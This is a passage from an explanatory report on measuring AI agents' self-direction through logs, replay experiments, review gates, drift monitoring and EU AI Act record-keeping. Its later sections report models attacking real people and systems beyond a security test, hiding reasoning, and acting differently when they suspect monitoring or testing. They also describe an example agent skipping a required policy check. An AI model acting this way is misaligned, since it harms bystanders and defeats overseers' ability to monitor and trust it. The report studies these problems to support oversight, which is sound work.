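Some researchers have tried to infer from behaviour alone whether a system is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's actions. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed mapping, whereas an agent picks actions that serve a goal. They give the two explanations equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

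Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over a set of possible agents, and M_d is the same average over a set of possible devices.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the square ahead and the last move. The possible agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more probable, by a far larger factor.

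The verdict depends on which explanations are in the two sets. In one trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The agent explanation fitted much better when the set of agents included some that change goals, but the device explanation fitted better when it didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

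The method also can't show how a system produces its behaviour. The experimenter supplied the triangle's moves, so a list of stored moves would have received the same score as a planner that took the same route. The three refund systems would also receive identical scores. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general point that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, and argues that we have to consider what a system could do under other conditions.

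### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build those other conditions into their definition. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They object that the earlier approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

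Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Its chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by choosing left it is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. If the mouse learns of the change and starts choosing left, its choice depended on where the cheese was. A mouse that always turns right out of habit would have behaved identically before the change.

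Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that varies one part of a system at a time and identifies the decisions and the goals they serve. They prove that it finds the right structure under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, which requires them to know about each change.
- They never switch between equally good options without a reason.
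- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
- The experimenter can alter any relationship in the model at will.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. Sampling noise alone can make a model switch between two equally good steps, so a different step in a single run proves little. A model may also fail to detect a change, or detect it and respond poorly.

The answer also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A thermostat would not adapt if someone converted its heater into a cooler, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which generally can't adapt once training stops, although the training process can. By this reasoning, the coded router together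 with its developers would also be an agent. Self-direction concerns what determines each step while the system runs, so an analyst should leave the developers out.

### A goal is not control of the next step

Later work has disputed how well anyone can measure goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, replaces the yes-or-no definition with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A simpler mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

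The score can't be computed from a log alone, because computing it requires running various policies in the environment. The score can also change for reasons that have little to do with the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different situations. If the "goal" can be the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so a script that always ran *abcdh* would count as perfectly directed towards running *abcdh*.

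Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measurement is possible. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each description of the goal may give a different result. Adding a second mouse whose moves depend on the first one's quickly makes the calculation intractable. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This objection seems strong against any claim to have found *the* goal of a system, but weaker against the method of changing something and observing the response. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still bases its definition of agency on *Discovering Agents*.

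Goal-directedness and self-direction are different quantities. A conventional program that plans delivery routes is strongly goal-directed because it finds a new route whenever a road closes, but no language model selects its steps. A model that calls tools haphazardly may select every step without pursuing any goal. An analyst of self-direction can use the experiments without deciding what goal the system has.

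The experiments also don't show where a model's habits came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that training and inputs determine a language model's responses, apart from random variation, so an objective supplied entirely from outside could explain any observed behaviour. The free refund model may have learned its routine from thousands of customer-service examples, but it still selects the steps at run time, which is all that self-direction requires.

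### Six changes to make

The table below lists six changes and the result expected from each refund system. These changes should be tested on a copy of the assistant with a dummy payment service, because some could otherwise send money to the wrong customer.

| Change | Coded router | Instructed model | Free model | Ambiguous result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat one request 20 times | same steps every time | nearly always the same steps | may vary | no variation |
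| Remove the search tool | stops, or takes a coded fallback | reports the problem or finds a substitute | finds another route, such as asking the customer | a handover to a supervisor |
| Make the usual path fail, by having the lookup return another customer's order | carries on unless a rule compares the names | may stop, or may keep to its rules | probably stops or looks again | the run carries on as usual |
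| Delete the rules from the prompt | no change | steps change if the rules determined them | has no rules to delete | no change in a system that had rules |
| Replace the model and keep the code | same steps, different wording | similar steps where the rules are precise | steps may change in many runs | the new model takes the same steps |
| Replay from a saved point with one result changed | changes step if a coded rule uses that result | changes step if a written rule uses it | changes step if the model finds it relevant | the change that a rule would predict |

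The repeated request should come first, because it shows how much the steps vary when nothing has changed. Fournier and colleagues used repeats to find unexpected branches in their calculator. Here the repeats also serve as a baseline for the other five tests. If the assistant searches in 3 of 20 identical runs, searching in 4 of 20 altered runs is no evidence of an effect. Repetition alone can't identify the router, though, for the same reason that entropy can't.

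An analyst can take the search tool off the model's list to test how the model plans around a known limit. Keeping the tool on the list but making it return an error tests how the model recovers from an unexpected failure, since the error appears only after the model has chosen the tool. Fallback code written in advance can produce similar behavior in both tests, especially for common faults such as timeouts. The most informative failures are therefore ones the developers had no reason to plan for, so the third test uses a valid record for the wrong customer.

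A model that continues despite the mismatch may have been free to stop but failed to notice it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of goals, where consistent failure may reflect limited ability, so it uses standard capability tests before altering the environment. For the refund assistant, the analyst could show the model the two names separately and ask whether they match. If the model can't tell them apart, the third test shows nothing about who controls the steps.

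Deleting the rules is the best way to distinguish an instructed model from a free one. If the policy check disappears from most runs once its rule is gone, the rule was causing the check. If the check remains, the model may have been ready to make it anyway, but the analyst should first look for the same rule elsewhere, such as in the description of the refund tool. The result can differ from step to step. For example, the model might always check the policy but search for missing dates only when told to, in which case only the searches result from the instruction. Adding a rule is less useful, because a free model that obeys it becomes an instructed one for that step.

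Replacing the model with a small program that always returns the same harmless sentence can settle whether code runs the steps. The router would take its usual steps and send odd replies. The other two systems would stall, because nothing would call the tools. Replacing one language model with another gives a less certain answer. Two models with similar training may take the same steps independently. The new model may also write its tool calls in a format that the program rejects, triggering a coded fallback that changes the steps for a reason unrelated to how the model selects them.

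No single test separates all three systems. Replacing the model with a fixed sentence separates the router from the other two, and deleting the rules can then separate the instructed model from the free one.

### Changing one step and running on

Rerunning a long task from the start with one change is a poor experiment, because the run may diverge by chance long before it reaches the change. Replay avoids this by restoring the run up to a chosen point and letting it continue from there. Developers built the existing replay methods to find faults, but the same designs can test what determines a step.

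*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, which records every exchange between a multi-agent system and its language model or tools. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the multi-agent system and intercepts each call. If the call exactly matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded result instead of making the call again; otherwise, the replay ends. SymTrace applies the change at the chosen point, and the model and tools respond live from then on.

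The researchers tested it on 536 failed runs of web tasks in three agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0. Replaying a run unchanged up to the point of failure reproduced the same failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay could reuse only two or three steps, and about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. Part of the remaining variation came from outside the model. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one for exceeding its rate limit.

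They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Someone who changed one instruction, reran one of these tasks and saw it fail would therefore have learned almost nothing about the instruction's effect.

Targeted changes repaired more failed runs than random changes or unguided reruns. When SymTrace returned to a step that showed symptoms of a fault and added a repair instruction, 20.15% of the failed runs succeeded. A single intervention at a random step repaired 3.73%, and up to three complete reruns without guidance repaired 6.90%. The experiment tested the choice of step and the wording of the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects.

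*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design to test explanations of failures. It saves the state of a run at every step. A language model proposes which step went wrong, and DoVer restores the run at that point, edits a message or a plan, and continues it three times. DoVer counts the explanation as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. With agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the edits turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on two harder sets of tasks, 28% on an easier set, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems.

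The share of inconclusive tests ranged from 29% on the easier set to 67% on one of the harder ones. Often the agents hadn't carried out the edited instruction. In one case the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen. The same thing can happen in a test of self-direction. If the next step doesn't change, the analyst has to check that the altered information reached the model and that the program allowed it to take a different step.

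DoVer also reports that several different edits could each repair the same failed run, so a successful edit doesn't prove there was only one cause. For the refund assistant, changing either the order date or the policy might turn a refund into a refusal, and both would be among the things the step depends on.

To adapt replay to the refund assistant, the analyst might restore a run just after an order lookup (*b*) that returned a delivery date. Suppose that in 20 unchanged continuations the assistant searches twice. The analyst then deletes the date from the lookup's result, continues the run another 20 times, and sees 17 searches. The effect is

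P(search | date deleted) − P(search | date present) = 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75

with a 95% margin of error of about 0.20, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This shows that the missing date causes the search, but any of the three designs could work that way, although the router would normally go from 0 searches to 20. The next test is to repeat both sets of continuations with the rule about missing dates deleted from the prompt. If the effect disappears, the written rule connected the date to the search. If it persists and a model's output still names the search, the model probably made the connection itself.

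Restarting a run from the middle requires more than a log of the agents' messages. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failed runs because the published ones contained only those messages. SymTrace stores each prompt, the model's settings, the available tools and the full results. Some replay systems are unsuitable because they don't let the agent choose again. *AgentReplay* (2026), which compares server speeds, only repeats the recorded calls, so its runs can't show what the agent would have chosen under different conditions.

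### Missing events and unreliable explanations

These tests depend on complete records of both the original and the altered runs. Developers can leave gaps when they set up logging, and an analyst can overlook whole sets of runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

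In a test of self-direction, one missing event can reverse the conclusion. If the program switches to a backup database when the order lookup fails, and the log omits the switch, the assistant will seem to have worked around the fault itself.

A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its actions, so reading its explanation of each step is no substitute for running the experiments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real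 people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If the refund assistant writes that it is searching because the order has no delivery date, the analyst can restore the date and see whether the search stops.

The absence of a stated reason is weak evidence too, because a model that calls the search tool without comment may have weighed several alternatives first. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's latest research, reports that recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out any working, and that they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when tests explicitly tell them to. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

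### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese account adds that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

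Anthropic has tried to detect such suspicion from inside its models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the suspicion changed the models' behaviour. Evaluators would need that estimate to correct test results for the suspicion.

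The changes described above could easily make a model suspect that it is being tested, since real shops seldom return a stranger's order record. If the free model responds to one by asking a supervisor, which it would never do with a real customer, the analyst would conclude that it is more cautious, and perhaps more dependent on people, than it is in live use. Suspicion can also hide a difference between systems. A free model that checks every policy carefully because it expects an audit will look like an instructed one.

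As a precaution, the analyst can run unaltered requests in the test copy and compare the assistant's steps with the live log. If the assistant skips the policy check on 5% of live requests but never on the same kinds of request in the copy, the copy is changing its behaviour before the analyst breaks anything. A match is evidence that the copy is reliable for ordinary requests, but it isn't evidence about strange ones.

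Faults that occur in live use offer another check, because nobody staged them. When the search service goes down for an afternoon, the analyst can see from the live log what the assistant does without it. The analyst can't choose the fault or hold everything else constant, so a prompt update on the same day could spoil the comparison. But if the assistant asks customers for their delivery dates in both the real outage and the staged one, it is less likely that it did so because it suspected a test.

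## Using the measurements in oversight and audits

A shop that buys a refund assistant often has only the seller's description of how it works. The shop may pay more for the assistant if the seller calls it an autonomous agent, or supervise it less if the seller calls it a fixed workflow. The shop can use traces and experiments to test either description, to help decide which steps a person should review, and to check whether an update has changed what the assistant does.

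### Checking a seller's claim

In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel use the term "agent washing" for companies calling conventional automation "agentic" or overstating an agent's autonomy, reliability or effect on the business. They are partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and are mainly concerned with what companies tell investors. They point out that specific claims are easier to test than vague ones. An outsider can compare "executes trades" with what a system does, but "assists with analysis" is hard to check.

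Suppose the seller says its assistant "autonomously resolves refund requests". This could mean that no person approves the refunds or that a model chooses the steps, and an auditor should test each meaning separately. Recorded approvals by a supervisor would disprove the first. The second is false if the program still takes its usual steps when the auditor replaces the model's output with a fixed sentence. Only the first meaning would be true of the coded router, so its seller could make the claim in good faith and still mislead a buyer.

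The opposite error is to describe a self-directing system as a fixed workflow. One step that the model chose when the program offered others is enough to disprove that description. Developers can make this error in good faith if they have a documented path and see that most runs follow it, and the refund assistant's fitness of 0.955 would seem to support them. A buyer who believes the description may test only the documented path, or assume that a new model will change only the wording of replies.

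Surveys can show how common each design is. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of the survey responses described systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the order of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with automated checks. Sixty survey respondents reported how many steps their deployed agents ran before a person intervened. The number was below 10 for 68% of the agents and below 5 for 47%.

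The step counts measure independence from people, so they don't show what chose the steps. Even the 16 structured workflows may have contained a good deal of self-direction. One of them, an insurance system, always looked up a patient's coverage, reviewed medical necessity and identified risks, in that order, but the agent completed each subtask on its own. An analyst who treated the subtasks as activities would find a fixed sequence, but might find many choices by looking at individual tool calls.

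The sample was also far from random, because Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the survey circulated through events and online groups for people who build agents. The researchers did not audit the systems to check practitioners' accounts of them. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now old. The study is good evidence that many teams in 2025 deliberately limited their agents to keep them reliable, but a buyer can't use it to learn how a particular product works today.

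### Deciding where people must review

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a way to decide from existing logs which decisions an AI agent could make alone. Their rule, which they call a gate, sends a decision to a person in situation s if any of three conditions holds:

N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h₀, or w(s) > w₀

N(s) is the number of times the situation occurs in the log, so the first condition applies when there is little past evidence. H(s) is the next-step entropy in that situation. The risk score w(s) runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the logarithm of the average value of the purchases involved. The organisation sets the three limits, τ, h₀ and w₀.

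They tested the gate on a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. They required at least 50 past examples and a risk score of at most 0.6, and varied the entropy limit.

| Entropy limit | Decisions that pass the gate | Cases in which every decision passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

At the stricter limit, an agent could make more than half of the decisions alone, but a person would have to step into nearly every case. Some gap between the share of decisions and the share of cases an agent can handle alone is inevitable, because one difficult decision is enough to stop a case. The average case has about five decisions, so if each passed independently with a probability of 0.722, about 20% of cases (0.722⁵) would pass in full. The actual share is higher, partly because difficult decisions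 tend to occur in the same cases.

The jump from 7.1% to 49.6% comes largely from a few busy points in the process. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 situations had enough examples, acceptable risk and an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits. They accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one. Most of these situations involved creating an order item, recording the arrival of goods or recording an invoice. An organisation in this position would probably gain more by finding out what determines the next step at those points than by adjusting the limit.

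How one defines a situation also matters. If it is just the last activity, the log has 42 situations. Pal and Bhattacharya then added the type of item, whether the company checks the invoice against a goods receipt, the value of the purchase, and whether a person or a system acted. That gave 668 situations. They defined a choice as a particular next step in a particular situation. The share of recorded decisions that were choices with fewer than 1,000 past examples rose from 3.2% to 12.5%. So even a log of 1.6 million events has few examples of some choices when situations are defined this specifically.

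Adding such details can also help, because a choice that looks unpredictable may become obvious once the analyst knows the value of the purchase. Entropy can therefore fall even as the number of comparable examples shrinks. The gate can then send a decision to a person because it is rare, even though a simple rule would settle it.

Pal and Bhattacharya also built a simple simulated agent from the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. When a decision passed the gate, the agent took the most common next step from the earlier cases. At a limit of 2 bits, its choice matched the log 63.7% of the time, close to the 67.5% they had predicted. This modest accuracy is unsurprising, since a 2-bit limit allows decisions as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely steps. Although 42.3% of the test cases passed the gate in full, the agent matched every step in only 16.1%. The agent's step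 might have worked just as well as the logged one, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

The log records the work of people and ordinary software, with no AI agent involved. The results therefore show how much autonomy the past data would support, but do not measure how much any existing agent directs itself.

The refund log shows how such a gate can fail. Suppose the shop requires 50 past examples, sets the entropy limit at 1.2 bits and has no risk score.

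| Last step | Times in the log | Next-step entropy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, read the request | 100 | 0.61 | passes |
| *b*, look up the order | 100 | 1.16 | passes |
| *c*, check the policy | 95 | 1.31 | a person reviews |
| *d*, refund | 80 | 0 | passes |
| *e*, refuse | 20 | 0 | a person reviews |
| *f*, search | 10 | 0 | a person reviews |

The gate passes 280 of the 405 decisions (69%), but the only runs that pass in full are the five *abdh* runs, in which the assistant refunded the customer without checking the policy. The most uncertain point comes after the policy check, so a run that skips the check also avoids the review. A risk score based on value wouldn't help if the refunds were small.

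The gate would catch these runs if it counted past examples of the proposed step as well as the situation. The assistant went straight from an order lookup to a refund only 20 times, below the shop's minimum of 50. A simpler safeguard is a rule that sends any refund without a policy check to a person, whatever the gate's result.

Pal and Bhattacharya also give a formula for the cost of review:

cost per case = c_A × decisions + (c_H − c_A) × reviewed decisions

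where c_A is the cost of an automated decision and c_H the cost of a reviewed one. The refund assistant averages 4.05 decisions per run, and this gate sends 1.25 of them to a person. At $0.10 for an automated decision and $3 for a reviewed one, each run costs $4.03. If code always sends the reply after a refusal, the 20 reviews at that point can't change the next step, and dropping them lowers the cost to $3.45. The gate can't identify these wasted reviews because it doesn't consider what selects each step. A person may still need to approve the refusal itself, but that review has to come before the customer hears about it.

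### Watching for change after an update

A new model can change the steps an agent takes, even if the model is better on average. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said newer models could break their workflows, and one kept older models running alongside the updates. Changes to the prompt or the tools can also alter an agent's steps. *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the logging rules in the EU's AI Act, lists detecting such drift among the purposes of a log.

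Monitoring starts with a baseline, a set of runs recorded while the model, prompt, code and tools stayed the same. The analyst then chooses a few counts to compare with later runs, such as refunds without a policy check. Overall scores are less useful because they can hide changes in these counts. If the number of unchecked refunds doubled from five to ten, the assistant's fitness would fall only from 0.955 to 0.950. If *abcdh* and *abdh* swapped frequencies, variant entropy would stay at exactly 1.92 bits, although half of all runs would now end in an unchecked refund.

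The shop next needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the true rate of unchecked refunds is 5%, and the shop examines its runs in batches of 100. For each threshold, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at 5% and the chance of an alarm if it rises to 10%.

| Alarm if unchecked refunds reach | False alarm in one batch | Alarm in one batch if the rate rises to 10% |
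| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 30% |

With one batch a week, the lower threshold would produce about three false alarms every two years. The higher one would produce about one every four or five years, but it would usually take longer to detect a real change. Larger batches reduce both false alarms and missed changes. With 400 runs and a threshold of 30, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% and the chance of detecting the doubled rate is about 96%. But the shop would wait longer for each result, so it might want an immediate alert for any unchecked refund above a certain amount.

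These figures assume that the baseline is accurate, but five unchecked refunds in 100 runs could easily come from a true rate of 8%. In that case, the threshold of 10 would raise an alarm in 28% of batches even if the assistant had not changed. Watching many counts at once also adds false alarms. With ten independent counts, each with a 2.8% chance of a false alarm, about one batch in four would trigger at least one.

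When an alarm goes off, the analyst should first check the log itself, because a renamed tool looks like a new activity and a broken logging wrapper looks like a skipped step. The requests may also have changed. After Christmas, for example, more customers may return old orders, and refusals will rise even if the assistant handles each order as it did before. If neither explains the alarm, the analyst can run a stored set of requests through the old and new versions, changing the model, prompt or tools one at a time. Running this comparison before releasing an update is even better.

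Self-direction can also change while the steps stay the same, for example if the developers move the 30-day limit from the code to the prompt and the model applies it perfectly. To notice this change, the analyst has to monitor the record of what selected each step and the versions of the code and prompt.

### When an auditor needs the code as well

An auditor can also assess a system without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the orchestration code of systems built with the AutoGen framework. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy: the actions the system can take, the environment it can affect, how the code coordinates the agents, how often the system consults a person, and how well people can monitor it. This method costs little and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent.

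Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.67 for coordination but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that AutoGen's standard settings don't show.

Only the coordination score comes close to measuring self-direction, and it depends mainly on whether the code limits the number of exchanges between agents. The five scores should stay separate because a single autonomy score would hide differences between them. For example, an application called Composio scored low on coordination because its agents interacted in a predetermined way, but it could run arbitrary code outside a protected environment without consulting anyone.

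Code and traces support different conclusions.

| Claim | What the code can show | What the traces can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The steps never vary | proves it if each step has only one possible successor | one different run disproves it |
| The model chooses its own route | where the model has a choice | how often it chose, if the log records what selected each step |
| Every refund follows a policy check | proves it if the program blocks refunds until the check is complete | one unchecked refund disproves it |
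| A person approves every refund | whether the program requires approval | whether the approvals took place |

An auditor who only needs to confirm that the program fixes every step can rely on the code alone, provided it is the version in use. Traces alone can disprove a claim that something always happens. If the code leaves an important choice to a model, the auditor needs both, because the code shows the options and the traces show which ones the model chose. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting code can miss behaviour that emerges only in complex environments or in response to users.

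Their scoring would also need adapting for many commercial systems. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own orchestration instead of using an outside framework, so an auditor could not look for the same standard settings in each.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging and oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary refund assistant probably falls outside these rules, but a system with the same design that assessed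 loan applications could be covered.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Letting a model make choices that code used to make might count as such a change, so operators have a reason to record when they do this.

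*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including when each use began and ended and who verified the result. It doesn't explicitly require other systems to log what selected each step or which alternatives were available.

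Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Six months may be too short to measure drift, since an organisation that deletes its logs after six months could lose its baseline before the next major update.

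The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the article includes no method for measuring autonomy. Cihon and colleagues quote the Act as describing autonomy as "independence of actions from human involvement", which is different from self-direction. A model-named share would still help an organisation decide where oversight is needed, but none of these articles prescribes that measure, fitness or entropy.

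More detailed rules may follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and shows the others as still in development. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Even a complete record of a system's actions may leave out how people supervised it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that organisational charts, which companies often offer as proof of oversight, are also insufficient. Better evidence would show who the reviewer is,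 what authority they have, what triggers a review and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### A model audit statement

An audit statement should show how far each conclusion depends on the log, the reference model and the experiments. The example below uses the refund log, with fictional dates, prompt details and test results.

| Part of the statement | Refund assistant |
| --- | --- |
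| Scope | We examined all 100 runs from 2 to 15 November 2026. The program, prompt, tools and model stayed the same throughout. We measured what selected each step, and did not assess the quality of the replies. |
| Log coverage | The log contains 505 steps and the options offered to the model at each call. The payment service's records confirm all 80 refunds. The policy database received no request in the five runs without a policy check. The log does not identify what selected 40 steps. |
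| Reference | We used the developers' documented path, which the program does not enforce. Code runs the first and last steps. The prompt requires a policy check before any refund and tells the model to apply the policy's time limit. |
| Results: path | Seventy runs followed the documented path. Fifteen checked the policy before looking up the order, ten added a search, and five issued a refund without a policy check, which broke the prompt's rule. Fitness, from alignments with unit costs, was 0.955. |
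| Results: selection | The model selected between 265 and 305 steps when others were available, or 52% to 60% of all steps. If the prompt determined all 95 policy checks and the 95 decisions based on them, the share falls to between 15% and 23%. |
| Human review | The support manager must approve refunds over $200. No refund in the sample exceeded that amount, so we did not observe an approval. |
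| Interventions | We ran a test copy 20 times under each condition. With a fixed sentence in place of the model's output, every run stopped after the first step. Removing the delivery date from an order raised the number of runs with a search from 2 to 17, although neither the code nor the prompt has a rule about missing dates. Deleting the prompt's policy rules raised the number of runs without a policy check from 1 to 3, which could easily be chance. |
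| Supported description | A language model selects some of the assistant's steps, including whether to search. The evidence does not support calling the assistant a fixed workflow or claiming that it always checks the policy before a refund. |
| Undetermined | We do not know what selected the 40 unidentified steps, why five runs skipped the policy check, or whether the model would usually check the policy without being told to. It may have behaved differently in the test copy because it suspected a test. A branch that fewer than 3% of runs take could be missing from the log. |
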